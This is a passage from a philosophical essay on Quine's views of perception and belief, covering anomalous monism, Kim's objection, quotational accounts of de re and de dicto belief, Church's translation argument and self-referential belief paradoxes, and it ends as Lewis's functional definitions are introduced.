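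This explains the lecture's title, a phrase from *King Lear*. Quine thought human beings were "forked" because, from their earliest sentences, they talk both about the rain and about one another's perceptions of it. In *The Esoteric Quine?*, Callaway describes the fork as a division between attending to the natural world and attending to other people.

A physicalist can accept this, though a critic might object that it makes talk of the physical world depend on talk of the mental. Quine was describing how people learn words, and a theory can explain things in a different order. Martha's judgment is itself an event in her nervous system, and physiologists might one day explain how the sight of Tom's face and the wet window caused it. Quine also avoids the circularity that Chisholm found in attempts to define belief, because he was not defining "perceives".

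Martha relies on *empathy*, the imaginative act that Quine had described in *Word and Object*. She considers Tom's expression and what is in front of him, and finds that she would say "It's raining" in his place. Quine compared her to a field linguist who judges that a speaker of an unknown language has noticed a rabbit. When she says that Tom perceives that it is raining, she identifies his state by its outward signs and specifies it with a sentence that she would use in his situation. She does not describe any mechanism in his brain.

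### Late trains, bowls and lasting beliefs

We also use "perceives that" with sentences that are hardly observational. At the station, Tom perceives that the train is late. Lateness isn't visible the way rain is, since one has to know when the train was due. But people who notice that a train is late tend to pace about, look at the clock and peer along the track, and we recognise this behaviour because we do the same. Quine thought that we imagine ourselves in Tom's position and "The train is late" comes naturally, without our deliberately assembling the evidence. He called this basis for the attribution "somewhat haphazard", and thought it firmer if Tom also says that the train is late.

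Quine probably had this part of the account by 1980. Tuboly quotes a sentence from the third lecture about our readiness to see "our own ways replicated in another person", and the same sentence appears in the book's discussion of the late train.

We can even report that someone perceives something permanent, such as that Randy is a dog. But the report is true only if the perceiver is just then becoming aware of it, and the further the reported sentence is from an observation sentence, the more we have to know or guess about the perceiver.

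Quine also used sentences to settle which object someone perceives. When Tom looks at a bowl, the light reaching his eyes has come from a lamp and bounced off the bowl. The distance at which his eyes focus shows that he is looking at the bowl rather than the lamp, and would also distinguish looking at a bowl in a mirror from looking at the mirror. But focus does not distinguish the bowl from its nearer half, or from a patch of its surface. Quine answered that what Tom perceives depends on which observation sentence he would volunteer. We say he perceives the bowl because, in his place, we would say "Bowl" and not "Surface of a bowl".

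Martha has less evidence when she reports what Tom believes than when she reports what he perceives. He can perceive that it is raining only if it is raining, so she can check by looking out of the window as well as at him. But he can believe that it is raining when it is dry. He also notices the rain at a particular moment, and this often shows in his face, whereas he may believe for fifty years that the earth rotates and hardly ever show it.

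Nunez reports that in 1980, when Quine moved from perception to belief, he relied on what people assert or, if we distrust them, on how they bet. As people build a theory of the world, they come to accept lasting sentences such as "The earth rotates". Each has a mentalistic counterpart, such as "Tom believes that the earth rotates". Quine thought that we add these belief reports to our theory of the world rather than build the theory out of them.

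Empathy can also lead people to see minds where there are none. Quine described animism as ascribing minds to bodies on an excessive scale, and suspected a trace of it in Aristotle's theory that earth naturally moves down and fire up. Someone who asks only what would come naturally to her in a thing's place will not learn from the answer whether the thing has a mind.

### One perception, one kind of perception, and perceiving in general

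The question of whether perceiving is physical may be about whether each perception is a physical event, whether "perceives that it is raining" matches a physical kind, or whether "perceives that" in general does.

Philosophers separate such questions by distinguishing *tokens* from *types*. The line "Rain, rain, go away" contains four word tokens but only three word types, because "rain" appears twice. Token identity therefore concerns single events, such as Tom's noticing the rain at ten past four on Tuesday, and type identity concerns kinds of events, such as perceptions that it is raining.

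If a mental kind matches a physical kind, each of its members is physical, because each fits the physical description. But the members of a kind can all be physical even if the kind matches no physical kind, as Fodor's example of monetary exchange shows.

Quine never doubted that each individual perception is physical. In the first lecture he said that each perceptual event can be described neurologically "at no exorbitant length".

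Quine was less consistent about whether "perceives that it is raining" matches a physical kind. According to Nunez, he held in 1980 that each individual case of "perceives that p", where "p" is an observation sentence, can in principle be described in physical terms. The perceptual events that go with one such sentence must be close enough to each other for someone to learn the same response to all of them.

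In *Pursuit of Truth*, however, Quine considered Tom separately from the population as a whole. Tom may see the drops, hear them on the roof or notice people opening umbrellas, so his perceptions that it is raining probably differ a good deal in his brain. Quine thought they might be too varied for anyone to describe in practice, even with full knowledge of Tom's neurology. But he was sure that they share some neural trait, because Tom learned to use one sentence for all of them. Across the population, nerve nets also differ with what people have learned and perhaps with their genes. In a section he rewrote for the 1992 edition, Quine said that a neurological rendering for everybody was "out of the question".

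This may be a smaller change than it seems. In the passages that Nunez quotes from the 1980 lecture, Quine describes how "the subject" learns to respond to a class of perceptual events, so he may have been thinking of one person at a time. In that case the later book adds a comparison between people and takes back little of what he had said about each person. He may also have meant that the rendering was possible only "in principle" and that nobody could write it out. But he had asked in the first lecture for descriptions of reasonable length. If he thought in 1980 that there was one for everybody's perceptions of rain, he later abandoned this view.

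Even in 1980, Quine saw "no hope" of a physical rendering of "perceives that" in general. The phrase is an *operator* that forms a description of a mental state when we add a sentence to it. A physical rendering would have to be a single rule that takes us from any observation sentence to the neural condition of perceiving that it is true. Separate neural descriptions for rain and for rabbits would not give us such a rule, just as a hotel can assign every guest a room without any formula for working out the room from the guest's name. Quine thought observation sentences were too diverse for one rule to cover them all. All that the various classes of perceptual events have in common is that each can be used to teach someone to name a thing or respond to it.

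But in the first lecture Quine had said that the term "perceptual event" probably does match a physical kind. Perceptual events all begin when something in the environment triggers the senses, often with an abrupt contrast, and the likely responses to them overlap. He granted that the kind would have vague edges, as mountains do. This is compatible with his view of "perceives that", because a neurologist might have a general sign that Tom is perceiving something but no general method for working out what he perceives.

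Quine made a more cautious claim about belief. He wrote in 1992 that the period when he believed that the earth rotates differed from his life before he believed it in at least some of his dispositions to say things, and that these must depend on peculiarities of his nervous system. He concluded that single instances of belief are neural states, except where a supposed belief is too indefinite to be real. His argument shows that there is some neural difference between the two periods, but not that this difference is the belief, since he had insisted in 1980 that a disposition to say "Yes" is not belief.

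### Davidson's argument for anomalous monism

Quine credited anomalous monism to Davidson, but Davidson reached it in another way. In "Mental Events" (1970), he started from three claims that look inconsistent:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events or result from them. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, for example, his perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to cause the sinking.
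2. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them. A strict law has no exceptions and no qualifications such as "other things being equal".
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Suppose Martha notices the rain and this makes her hand move to shut the window. Davidson's claim about causes requires a strict law here, but his claim about mental events seems to rule one out.

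Davidson's solution was that laws cover events only under certain descriptions. In a 1963 paper he had given the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody expects a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, but there may be laws that cover the same two events when we describe them in terms of air pressure and wind speed.

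According to the argument, a strict law covers Martha's noticing the rain and the movement of her hand. The law cannot describe her noticing in mental terms, because there are no strict laws about mental events under mental descriptions. So it must describe her noticing in physical terms. Any event that has a physical description is a physical event, so her noticing the rain is a physical event. The same reasoning applies to every mental event that causes or results from a physical event, but not to any mental events that have no causal connection with anything physical.

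Philosophers had usually taken a lack of laws connecting mind and body to count against identifying mental events with physical ones, so it is surprising that Davidson used it as a premise for identifying them. His argument also needs other premises, which not everyone accepts. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, argued in 1971 that one event can cause another without any exceptionless law covering the two.

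Davidson argued that there are no strict laws about the mental because we have to treat people as largely rational when we say what they believe and want. Suppose that Tom says it is raining and then goes out without an umbrella. We try to make sense of this, perhaps by supposing that he likes getting wet or was joking. If nothing he said or did fitted together, we would have no grounds for ascribing any particular belief to him. Neurologists do not have to assume rationality when they describe nerve cells. If there were a strict law that anyone in a certain neural state believes that it is raining, neurologists who found Tom in that state would have to ascribe the belief to him, however badly it fitted everything else he believed, wanted and did. Davidson thought that we could not accept such a law without giving up the standards by which our reports count as reports about belief.

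This may not rule out strict laws. People judged temperature by touch and by thermometers before physicists connected it with the motion of molecules, so two concepts can start with different kinds of evidence and still turn out to match. A defender of Davidson can answer that we revise the beliefs we attribute to people to make them more reasonable, and that we don't correct thermometer readings for that reason. This is a real difference, but the defender would still need a further argument to show that the requirements of rationality could never agree exactly with some neural condition.

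Quine denied type identity on the empirical ground that brains vary greatly. In a town where everybody had the same nerve net and the same history of learning, this would not be a reason to deny that perceptions of rain match a neural kind. But the inhabitants would still have to treat one another as mostly rational to ascribe beliefs, so Davidson's reason for denying strict laws would still apply. Verhaegh similarly warns that Quine's anomalous monism differs from Davidson's in important respects, although Quine used Davidson's term for his own view.

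Empathy also differs slightly from a requirement of rationality. Suppose a roulette player has seen red come up five times and thinks black is now due. An ascriber who imagines herself at the table may be tempted to make the same mistake and will readily ascribe it to him, while one who asked only what it would be reasonable to think would not. Davidson allowed that people make mistakes, but thought we can recognise them only against a background of beliefs that make sense.

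In *The Esoteric Quine?*, Callaway thinks that Quine's 1980 remarks on perception pose a problem for Davidson. If Martha can rely on regular connections between the rain and Tom's perception of it, there are regularities linking the physical and the mental, and scientists can study and refine them. Davidson could accept this, since he denied only that such regularities could become strict laws. Martha's rule of thumb has many exceptions, as when Tom is looking at the rain but thinking about something else.

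### Kim's objection

In "The Myth of Nonreductive Materialism" (1989), Jaegwon Kim argued that if Davidson is right, mental properties make no causal difference, even if every mental event is physical. In Davidson's theory, events are causes and effects only if they fall under strict laws, and these laws involve only physical properties. It seems that one could redistribute the mental properties among events, or remove them, without changing which events cause which.

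Ernest Sosa published an example in 1984 that shows why this is worrying. Someone fires a gun, and the loud shot kills a man. The loudness had nothing to do with his death, since he would have died even if the gun had had a silencer. If Kim is right, the fact that an event in Martha's brain was a noticing of rain had just as little to do with her shutting the window.

Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that causation is a relation between events, however we describe them. He thought that if Martha's noticing the rain caused her hand to move, it makes no sense to ask whether it did so as a mental event or as a physical one. Descriptions matter only when we state laws or give explanations. However, we do seem to understand this kind of question in Sosa's example, where there was only one shot but we can still ask which of its features mattered.

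Davidson also argued that mental properties depend on physical ones, so that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically. If so, Kim is wrong to suppose that we could change an event's mental properties and leave its physical properties alone. But this dependence does not by itself show that mental properties cause anything. The shadow of a car on a straight, sunny road cannot speed up unless the car does, but the shadow doesn't push anything.

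Davidson argued more promisingly that generalisations with exceptions can also be relevant to causes. People who notice rain coming in usually shut the window, which supports the claim that Martha would have left the window open if she had not noticed the rain. The man, however, would have died even if the shot had been quiet, so mental properties do better than loudness by this test. Kim would still say that the physical properties of the event were enough to move Martha's hand, and that Davidson has not explained what the mental properties add.

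The objection is less of a problem for Quine. He looked to neurology for the ultimate explanation of behaviour, and wrote in 1992 that the physical explanation of neural events proceeds without any mental laws. He called only our ways of grouping these events "irreducibly mental". If someone told him that the groupings themselves cause nothing, he would have had little reason to disagree. But he also said that we use them to explain what people do, and he did not make clear how an explanation can succeed if it groups events by features that make no difference to what happens.

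### Attitude reports and natural science

According to Nunez, Quine held in the 1980 lecture that people could not have developed the language of science without the idioms of propositional attitude, but that these idioms have "no place in an austere natural science". His reason was that their meaning depends on context, even more than that of "perceives that" does. As he had observed in *Word and Object*, how far Martha may depart from Tom's words depends on why she is reporting him. Scientists do not want their laws to vary with the purposes of whoever states them.

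By 1992 Quine had admitted some attitude reports into the extensional logic he wanted for science. He now treated a content clause as a quoted sentence, which let him state *de dicto* reports, those that give the sentence believed. He still excluded *de re* reports, which say of an actual thing that someone believes something about it.

A *de dicto* report that Tom believes that the earth rotates can therefore belong to the same language as the report that he weighs seventy kilograms, and the same rules of inference apply to both. Quine still found mentalistic terms odd because they do not connect usefully with the concepts and causal laws of natural science. A doctor can use Tom's weight to calculate his dose of a drug, but has no similar use for his belief about the earth.

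This supports attitude reports less than it may seem to, because logic alone excludes few terms. "Is haunted" also obeys the rules of logic, but that is no evidence that any house is haunted. Quine gave a better reason for taking attitude reports seriously when he said that mentalistic terms, though vague, have together long helped us predict and explain what people do. He referred readers to Davidson and Daniel Dennett for more on this. In 1960 he had concluded that a science of intention would be empty. In 1992 he wrote that mentalistic terms "complement natural science in their incommensurable way", which allows for a science that uses them, as long as nobody expects to derive it from neurology.

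## Treating what is believed as a quoted sentence

Quine treated a content clause as a quoted sentence, and in doing so answered an old question about what kind of thing people believe. There seem to be such things, because we say that Tom and Martha believe the same thing, or that everything Ralph believes is true. The traditional answer is that people believe *propositions*, and many philosophers take a proposition to be the meaning of a sentence. "It's raining" and the German "Es regnet" would then express the same proposition, and Tom could believe it whichever language he spoke.

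Quine disliked meanings because he saw no clear way to tell when two of them are the same. The usual test is whether the expressions for them are logically equivalent. Quine argued in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) that this test raises further questions. He also said he had proved that, for the meanings of predicates such as "is a spy", the test leads to a contradiction when combined with the logic of *Principia Mathematica*.

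We can at least tell when two sentences are the same, because we can spell them. So Quine took the thing Tom believes to be the content clause itself, a sentence in the ascriber's language, and read "that" as an opening quotation mark. "Tom believes that it's raining" becomes

Tom believes "It's raining".

The quoted sentence sometimes needs different wording from the report. If a man believes that he is Napoleon, the sentence he believes is "I am Napoleon". Quine also suggested reserving "utter" for reports of a speaker's exact words, to distinguish them from reports of the substance of what the speaker said.

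### Spelling out a belief

Quotation is a clear case of an opaque context. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but "Tully" has five letters and "Cicero" has six. In an early discussion, Quine said that replacing a person's name inside quotation marks is no more justified than replacing "cat" inside "cattle". If a belief report contains a hidden quotation, that would explain why replacing one name with the other can make the report false.

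This explains opacity but does not yet remove it. A report with a quotation in it still has a lump in the middle where the ordinary rules of logic do not apply. Quine removed the lump by spelling. We give each letter a name, give the space a name too, and use a sign such as "+" for joining them in order. "Tom believes that Tully ran" then becomes (ignoring the capital)

Tom believes tee + yu + el + el + wy + space + ar + ay + en.

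The word "Tully" no longer occurs in the report, so there is nothing to replace when we learn that Tully was Cicero. The report contains names of letters instead, and it stays true if we replace any of them with another term for the same letter, such as "the first letter of the alphabet" for "ay". We can even replace the whole spelled-out name. If "Tully ran" is the first sentence in Tom's exercise book, then Tom believes the first sentence in his exercise book, in Quine's sense of "believes", even if he has forgotten that it is there. The report is extensional because it relates Tom to a string of letters, and its truth doesn't depend on how we refer to the string.

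Treating what is believed as a quoted sentence may seem to ignore what the words mean. Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, distinguished ordinary uses of "nine" from accidental occurrences, such as the one in "canine". The meaning of "nine" seems relevant in "Hegel believed that nine is greater than five", but Kaplan attributed to Quine the view that such occurrences are like the accidental ones.

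Quine can agree that the meaning matters. Whether Tom believes a string of letters depends on how English speakers use it, but we can still refer to the string by spelling it. Similarly, whether a key opens a lock depends on the key's shape, but we can refer to the key by the number on its tag. The difficult part of a belief report is then the verb, because we can identify what Tom is related to by spelling it, but we still have to explain what it takes for him to be related to it.

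### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

In the 1956 version of Quine's best-known example, a man called Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and thinks the man is a spy. Ralph also knows of Bernard J. Ortcutt, a grey-haired, respected member of the community whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph is sure that Ortcutt is not a spy, and does not know that Ortcutt is the man in the brown hat.

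Before he noticed the man in the hat, Ralph presumably believed that there are spies, as most of us do. Now there is also someone whom he believes to be a spy. Logicians write "∃x" for "there is someone, x, such that", and the two reports then differ in where this phrase goes:

Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy).

∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy).

The report that Ralph believes there are spies is *de dicto*, and the report that there is someone he believes to be a spy, which is about an actual man, is *de re*. If we put quotation marks in place of "that", we get

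Ralph believes "∃x (x is a spy)".

∃x (Ralph believes "x is a spy").

The *de dicto* report still works, because its quotation marks enclose a complete sentence. The *de re* report fails, because the "x" inside its quotation marks is just a letter in a quoted string, as unrelated to the "∃x" outside as the "x" in "exam" would be. "There is someone such that 'exam' has four letters" is true if anyone exists at all, and gives no information about that person.

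We could try to repair the report by replacing the inner "x" with a description, but the result depends on which description we choose. Ralph believes "The man in the brown hat is a spy" and rejects "The man at the beach is a spy", though both descriptions fit Ortcutt. In 1956 Quine concluded that such reports, as they stand, do not relate Ralph to any man, and that it makes no sense to put "∃x" outside "believes that" and "x" inside.

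Salmon (1995), in *Relational Belief*, replies with an example about time, written when the elder George Bush was president. "In 1978, George Bush was a Republican" is true. Replacing the name with "the United States President" makes the sentence false on one reading, since the president in 1978 was a Democrat. But nobody concludes that it is nonsense to ask whether Bush himself was a Republican in 1978. So a failed replacement does not show that a question about the man himself is nonsense.

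Salmon prefers Bertrand Russell's 1905 theory, on which a proposition can contain Ortcutt himself rather than a description of him. Ralph believes the proposition that consists of Ortcutt and being a spy. In Salmon's view, Ralph also believes its opposite, without realising that both are about the same man.

I think Salmon shows that *de re* reports are coherent for anyone who accepts such propositions. They fail under quotation partly because Quine treats what is believed as a quoted sentence, and a man cannot be part of a string of letters. But Russell's theory does not remove another of Quine's worries. Something must connect Ralph's thoughts with Ortcutt rather than somebody else, and in 1992 Quine wrote that he could conceive of "no adequate guidelines" for saying what.

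### The shortest spy

In 1956 Quine still thought that *de re* reports were indispensable. They are not only about belief. A man who says "I want a sloop" may have a particular boat in mind, or he may want only what Quine called "relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. To keep both kinds of report, Quine took Ortcutt's name out of the quotation:

Ralph believes "y is a spy" satisfied by Ortcutt.

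Believing is here a three-way relation between Ralph, a string with a gap marked by "y", and Ortcutt. Because "Ortcutt" is now outside the quotation marks, we can replace it with "the man at the beach" or with "someone". Quine first stated this with the meaning of the predicate in place of the string, but he called meanings "creatures of darkness" and then showed how to avoid them.

The drawback is that Ralph also believes "y is not a spy" to be satisfied by Ortcutt, since he trusts the man at the beach. Quine did not think this made Ralph irrational, because Ralph does not believe "y is a spy and y is not a spy" to be satisfied by anyone.

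Suppose Ralph thinks that the man in the brown hat is taller than the man at the beach, and both are Ortcutt. If we replace both descriptions with the same variable, Ralph seems to believe "y is taller than y" satisfied by Ortcutt, which would be absurd. According to Salmon, Kaplan solved this in 1986 by using two different variables. Ralph then believes "y is taller than z" satisfied by Ortcutt as y and Ortcutt as z, without realizing that they are the same man.

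It is harder to say when we may take a name out. Quine called this step *exportation*, and in 1956 he thought it was generally valid. If Ralph believed "Ortcutt is a spy", we could conclude that Ralph believed "y is a spy" satisfied by Ortcutt. Kaplan's example of the shortest spy shows what goes wrong:

1. Ralph believes that there are spies, and that no two of them are exactly the same height.
2. He concludes that the shortest spy is a spy.
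3. By exportation, he believes of the shortest spy that he or she is a spy.
4. So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

Ralph can do all this by thinking alone, without suspecting anybody. If the reasoning is valid, there is almost no difference between having a suspect and merely thinking that there are spies. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine credited the philosopher Robert Sleigh with refuting attempts to explain *de re* belief through descriptions in this way.

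Kaplan's solution allows exportation only when the name or description *represents* the person to Ralph. It must refer to that person, be vivid enough to play a large part in Ralph's thinking, and come from the person in a suitable way, roughly as a photograph comes from whoever stood in front of the camera. "The man in the brown hat" plausibly meets these conditions, but "the shortest spy" does not. Cohen (2008), in lecture notes on Kaplan's paper, supposes that Ralph suspects a man he saw on the number 72 bus, who happens to be the shortest spy. Ralph then believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy, but because of what he saw on the bus, not because of his reasoning about heights.

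Kaplan's approach should appeal to a physicalist who accepts the quotational account, because it explains a *de re* belief as a *de dicto* belief plus a connection with the person, and at least part of that connection is causal. But it is hard to say how much vividness the approach requires, and Salmon reports that Kaplan himself gave up the project.

In "Intensions Revisited" (1977), Quine tried a simpler restriction, allowing exportation if Ralph knows who Ortcutt is. But he argued in the same paper that "knowing who" means nothing definite until we know why someone is asking. We might want the name of a person whose face we can see, or the face of a person whose name we have. So Quine gave up on *de re* reports for science. In 1992 he wrote that finding out what such a report amounts to would require questioning Ralph and listing the relevant sentences he believes. At best the report is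 a starting point.

The list is clearly better for predicting what Ralph will do. Someone who knows which sentences Ralph believes can predict that he will greet the man from the beach and follow the man in the hat. Knowing only that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy is not enough to tell whether Ralph will greet him or follow him. But the list leaves out that both attitudes are towards the same man, which could matter to Ortcutt.

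### Crawford's defence of the 1956 account

Quine may have given up too early. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, Crawford (2008) argues that the trouble comes from confusing whether someone's attitude relates him to a particular thing with whether he knows which thing it is. Suppose a circus hires a hunter to catch its escaped lions. He has never seen these lions and could not pick them out, but he is after them in particular and will not be paid for others.

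Belief works the same way in another of Crawford's examples. Ralph overhears the end of a conversation in a bar and comes to believe that the man described in T. S. Eliot's poem "Mr. Apollinax" was a logicist, someone who thinks mathematics is part of logic. If the poem is about Bertrand Russell, Ralph believes of Russell that he was a logicist. His belief is true only if Russell was one, even though Ralph doesn't know who the man in the poem is.

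On this view, being related to someone in thought requires very little, so the shortest spy is no longer a counterexample. If there is a shortest spy, Ralph does have a belief about that person, though not the sort that would interest the FBI. This is consistent, but it makes *de re* reports much less informative than Quine wanted. In *Pursuit of Truth* he still spoke of the "vital difference" between spotting a suspect and merely believing that there are spies. Crawford can draw that difference only by adding that Ralph has some stronger connection with the suspect, and Crawford doubts that a general account of that connection is possible.

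Crawford also answers an objection from Kaplan. Suppose Ralph stops thinking that the man at the beach is innocent, but does not come to think he is a spy either. It now seems true that Ralph does not believe Ortcutt to be a spy. But Ralph still suspects the man in the brown hat, so it also seems true that he does believe Ortcutt to be a spy. Kaplan thought Quine's account could not describe this change of mind without contradiction.

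Following Brian Loar's 1972 proposal, Crawford puts Ralph's way of thinking of Ortcutt into the predicate. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is *the man in the brown hat and a spy*. He does not believe of him that he is *the man at the beach and a spy*, and no longer believes of him that he is *the man at the beach and not a spy*. These claims can all be true together. It follows that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, because believing it under one way of thinking of him is enough.

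Crawford defends the version of Quine's account that uses meanings, and leaves quotation aside. But the answer to Kaplan seems to work just as well if we quote the predicate "y is the man in the brown hat and y is a spy", so we need some other reason to choose between meanings and sentences.

### What the cat believes

Quine held that we can say what someone believes by quoting a sentence, even if the believer doesn't know the sentence. He wrote that a cat can believe "A mouse is in there". The words come from the person ascribing the belief, who finds them by empathy. In 1956 Quine had similarly described a mouse's fear of a cat as a relation between the mouse and an English sentence. He thought this was a little like calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise, when the current did turn that way but there were no clocks.

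In 1956 Quine described the relation as "believes-true", which Salmon rightly calls misleading. A mouse cannot think that a sentence is true, because it has no concept of sentences or truth. Quine later dropped the word "true".

The quotational account allows creatures without language, and would allow machines, to have beliefs. But it does not determine which sentence we should quote. Ralph can reject "The man at the beach is a spy", which gives us a reason not to use that description when we report his suspicion, but the cat can't reject anything we say about it. If the mouse is the youngest animal in the house, we would still hesitate to report that the cat believes "The youngest animal in the house is in there". But "A mouse is in there", "Food is in there" and "Something small and quick is in there" all seem reasonable, and the cat may wait by the hole in the same way whichever we choose.

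One could conclude that the cat's belief is less definite than any English sentence, or that sentences are the wrong way to specify what cats believe. In "Propositional Objects" (1969), Quine tried an alternative that doesn't use sentences.

Quine's example was a cat that wants to be on a roof. We might say that the cat wants a state of affairs, and identify this with the class of all possible arrangements of matter in which the cat is on the roof. Quine showed how to do this without assuming that unreal worlds exist. We can describe an arrangement by saying which points in space and time contain matter. Four numbers locate each point, so a set of these quadruples can represent the arrangement. Quine already accepted numbers and sets because physicists need them.

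But many of these arrangements contain several similar cats, and it is unclear which of them is the cat with the wish. Quine's answer was to measure every position from the cat. The cat then wishes for one of the arrangements in which the body at the centre is on the roof, so nobody has to identify the cat from one arrangement to another. David Lewis later developed this idea to explain beliefs people have about themselves, such as the belief someone would express by saying "I am Napoleon".

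A class of arrangements is the same class however we describe it, so this account is extensional too. We also don't have to choose between "mouse" and "food" when exactly the same arrangements would satisfy both descriptions. This is a disadvantage for people, because "Two plus two is four" and the hardest theorem in mathematics are both true whatever the arrangement of matter, and so correspond to the same class, but Tom may believe only one of them. Some of the vagueness remains even for the cat, since we would have to decide whether its wish includes arrangements with a cardboard roof. By 1992 Quine was using quoted sentences for both people and animals.

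### Church's German reader

The logician Alonzo Church objected to all accounts of this kind in 1950, before Quine had published his. Suppose a man believes that there are unicorns. A physicalist who wants to avoid propositions might say that he is related to the English sentence "There are unicorns". Church imagined translating both reports into German for a reader who knows no English. She would learn what the man believes from "Er glaubt, dass es Einhörner gibt", but she would learn only that he is related to some foreign words from a German report that quotes the English sentence. Since the translations give her different information, Church concluded that the original reports do not mean the same.

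A translator could also translate the quoted words, as translators of novels do with dialogue. This makes the report useful to the German reader, but Quine cannot call it the same report, because if we spell the English sentence letter by letter, a correct translation must spell the same letters.

Quine accepted Church's point in 1956, but replied that he had claimed only that the ordinary report and its replacement are true in the same cases, not that they have the same meaning. He gave little weight to the stricter demand for sameness of meaning because he thought the notion was too obscure.

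Salmon thinks this reply defeats the purpose of the account. If the ordinary report is true and commits us to a proposition, we are still committed to the proposition after we stop using the report. Quine could deny that ordinary belief reports are true, which would be extreme, or deny that they commit us to propositions. Salmon recommends that he accept propositions instead.

I think Quine should deny the commitment. In ordinary speech, "that there are unicorns" does not clearly name anything, and he can choose something suitable for it to name. Mathematicians do this when they define the ordered pair of two numbers as a certain set. Nobody thinks people had always meant that set by "ordered pair", and several other sets would serve equally well. Salmon says that if Quine denies the commitment, he must find an analysis that meets Church's standard, but mathematicians do not hold their definitions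 to that standard.

Church's argument still leaves a difficulty for the replacement, because the same string of letters can belong to two languages. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Quine therefore had to say that someone believes a sentence *in a certain language*. He found this more disturbing than Church's point about meaning, because it is not clear when we have one language and when we have two, and he regretted having to "add obscurity to obscurity".

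It also becomes harder to say that people agree. If an English ascriber reports that the man believes "There are unicorns", and a German one reports that he believes "Es gibt Einhörner", they have named different sentences. Whether they ascribe the same belief depends on whether one sentence is a correct translation of the other, and Quine did not think there is always a fact about that. Someone who believes in propositions can say that both ascribers named the same one. Quine would answer that this only looks clearer, because we would have to decide which translations are correct before we could say when two sentences express the same proposition.

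### Sentences about what Tom does not believe

Spelling brings a further problem. Once a language has names for its own letters and a way of joining them, someone can use it to write sentences about themselves. Quine gave an example about truth in *Pursuit of Truth*, and it is easy to adapt it to Tom:

"yields a sentence that Tom does not believe when appended to its own quotation" yields a sentence that Tom does not believe when appended to its own quotation.

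If we append the quoted words to their own quotation, as instructed, we get the sentence we started with, which we can call D. D is true if Tom does not believe D, and false if he does.

This alone is not a contradiction. Either there is a truth that Tom does not believe, or he believes something false, and both happen to everyone. The trouble comes when we add strong assumptions about Tom. Richard Montague proved the first result of this kind in 1963, for necessity treated as a predicate of sentences. Montague's proof uses the principle that whatever is necessary is true, which has no counterpart for belief. But in 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that a similar problem arises for belief if the believer is idealised enough. Suppose that

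- Tom believes everything that follows logically from what he believes, and he knows enough about spelling to believe that D is true if and only if he does not believe it;
- for each sentence, Tom believes that if he believes it, it is true;
- whenever Tom believes a sentence, he also believes that he believes it.

Tom can now reason, "If I believed D, it would be true, and then I would not believe it. So I do not believe D. But then D is true." Since he believes whatever follows from his beliefs, he believes D. He therefore believes that he believes D. But he has also concluded that he does not believe D, so his beliefs contradict each other. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so Tom believes every sentence.

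Montague concluded from his result that we should not treat necessity as a predicate of sentences. Logicians often use an *operator* instead, a phrase such as "Tom believes that" which attaches to a sentence without naming it. We cannot write D in a language that has only the operator and no names for sentences. But treating belief this way means giving up Quine's account, because such an operator is opaque.

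The simplest reply on Quine's behalf is that nobody is like Tom. People do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, since someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem. People also have beliefs that they are unaware of, and they do not always trust their own beliefs. Martha may think that she could believe she locked the door and be wrong. The proof applies only to someone who meets all three assumptions.

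I think this is a good defence of the quotational account as an account of actual people's beliefs. It is less helpful for a theory of ideally rational belief, because it seems an ideal reasoner ought to satisfy some of the assumptions.

A defender of ideal reasoners can restrict the sentences to which the assumptions apply. Quine dealt with the corresponding paradox about truth by using a series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences that do not contain it or any later one. If we did the same with belief, "Martha believes that Tom believes that it's raining" would need two belief predicates, one for Tom and a higher one for Martha. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1986 that one can also keep a single predicate without contradiction, if the principles cover only sentences that have a counterpart in a language with operators. Those include ordinary beliefs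 about other people's beliefs, but not D.

Propositions do not automatically avoid the problem either. Suppose the only sentence on a blackboard is "Tom does not believe the proposition that the sentence on this blackboard expresses". If it expresses a proposition, Tom can reason about that proposition just as he did about D. A philosopher who talks about propositions as freely as Quine talked about sentences will therefore need some restriction too.

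## Defining belief and desire by their causes, effects and history

Spelling out a sentence identifies what Tom believes, but doesn't explain what it takes for him to believe it. Quine's main rivals try to explain this by defining believing, wanting and similar states together, in terms of what usually causes them and what they cause. Such a definition is called a *functional definition*, and philosophers who think mental states can be defined this way are called *functionalists*.

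In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), the philosopher David Lewis used a detective story to explain how this could work. A detective gathers everyone in a country house and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names and the detective doesn't explain them, but his listeners gradually learn what they mean, because X is whoever did what X does in the story. If they find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

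The detective could have begun "There are three people such that …" and explained the murder just as well. A sentence that replaces a theory's new names in this way is called its *Ramsey sentence*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis (1970) had already turned this into a general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. He divided a theory's words into the new terms it introduces and the old terms people already understood, and used the old terms to define the new ones.

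### Rain, umbrellas and staying dry

We can try the method on a very small theory about Martha:

1. Rain falling in front of Martha's open eyes causes her to believe that it is raining.
2. Having a cold causes Martha to want to stay dry.
3. When Martha leaves the house, believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry together cause her to carry her umbrella, and neither does so without the other.

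The new terms are the two mental ones. The first sentence avoids "sees", which is a mental word too, and "carry her umbrella" describes only how her body moves. If B is the state of believing that it is raining and D is the state of wanting to stay dry, we can write the theory as

T(B, D): Rain in front of Martha's open eyes causes her to be in B. Having a cold causes her to be in D. When she leaves the house, B and D together cause her to carry her umbrella, and neither does so without the other.

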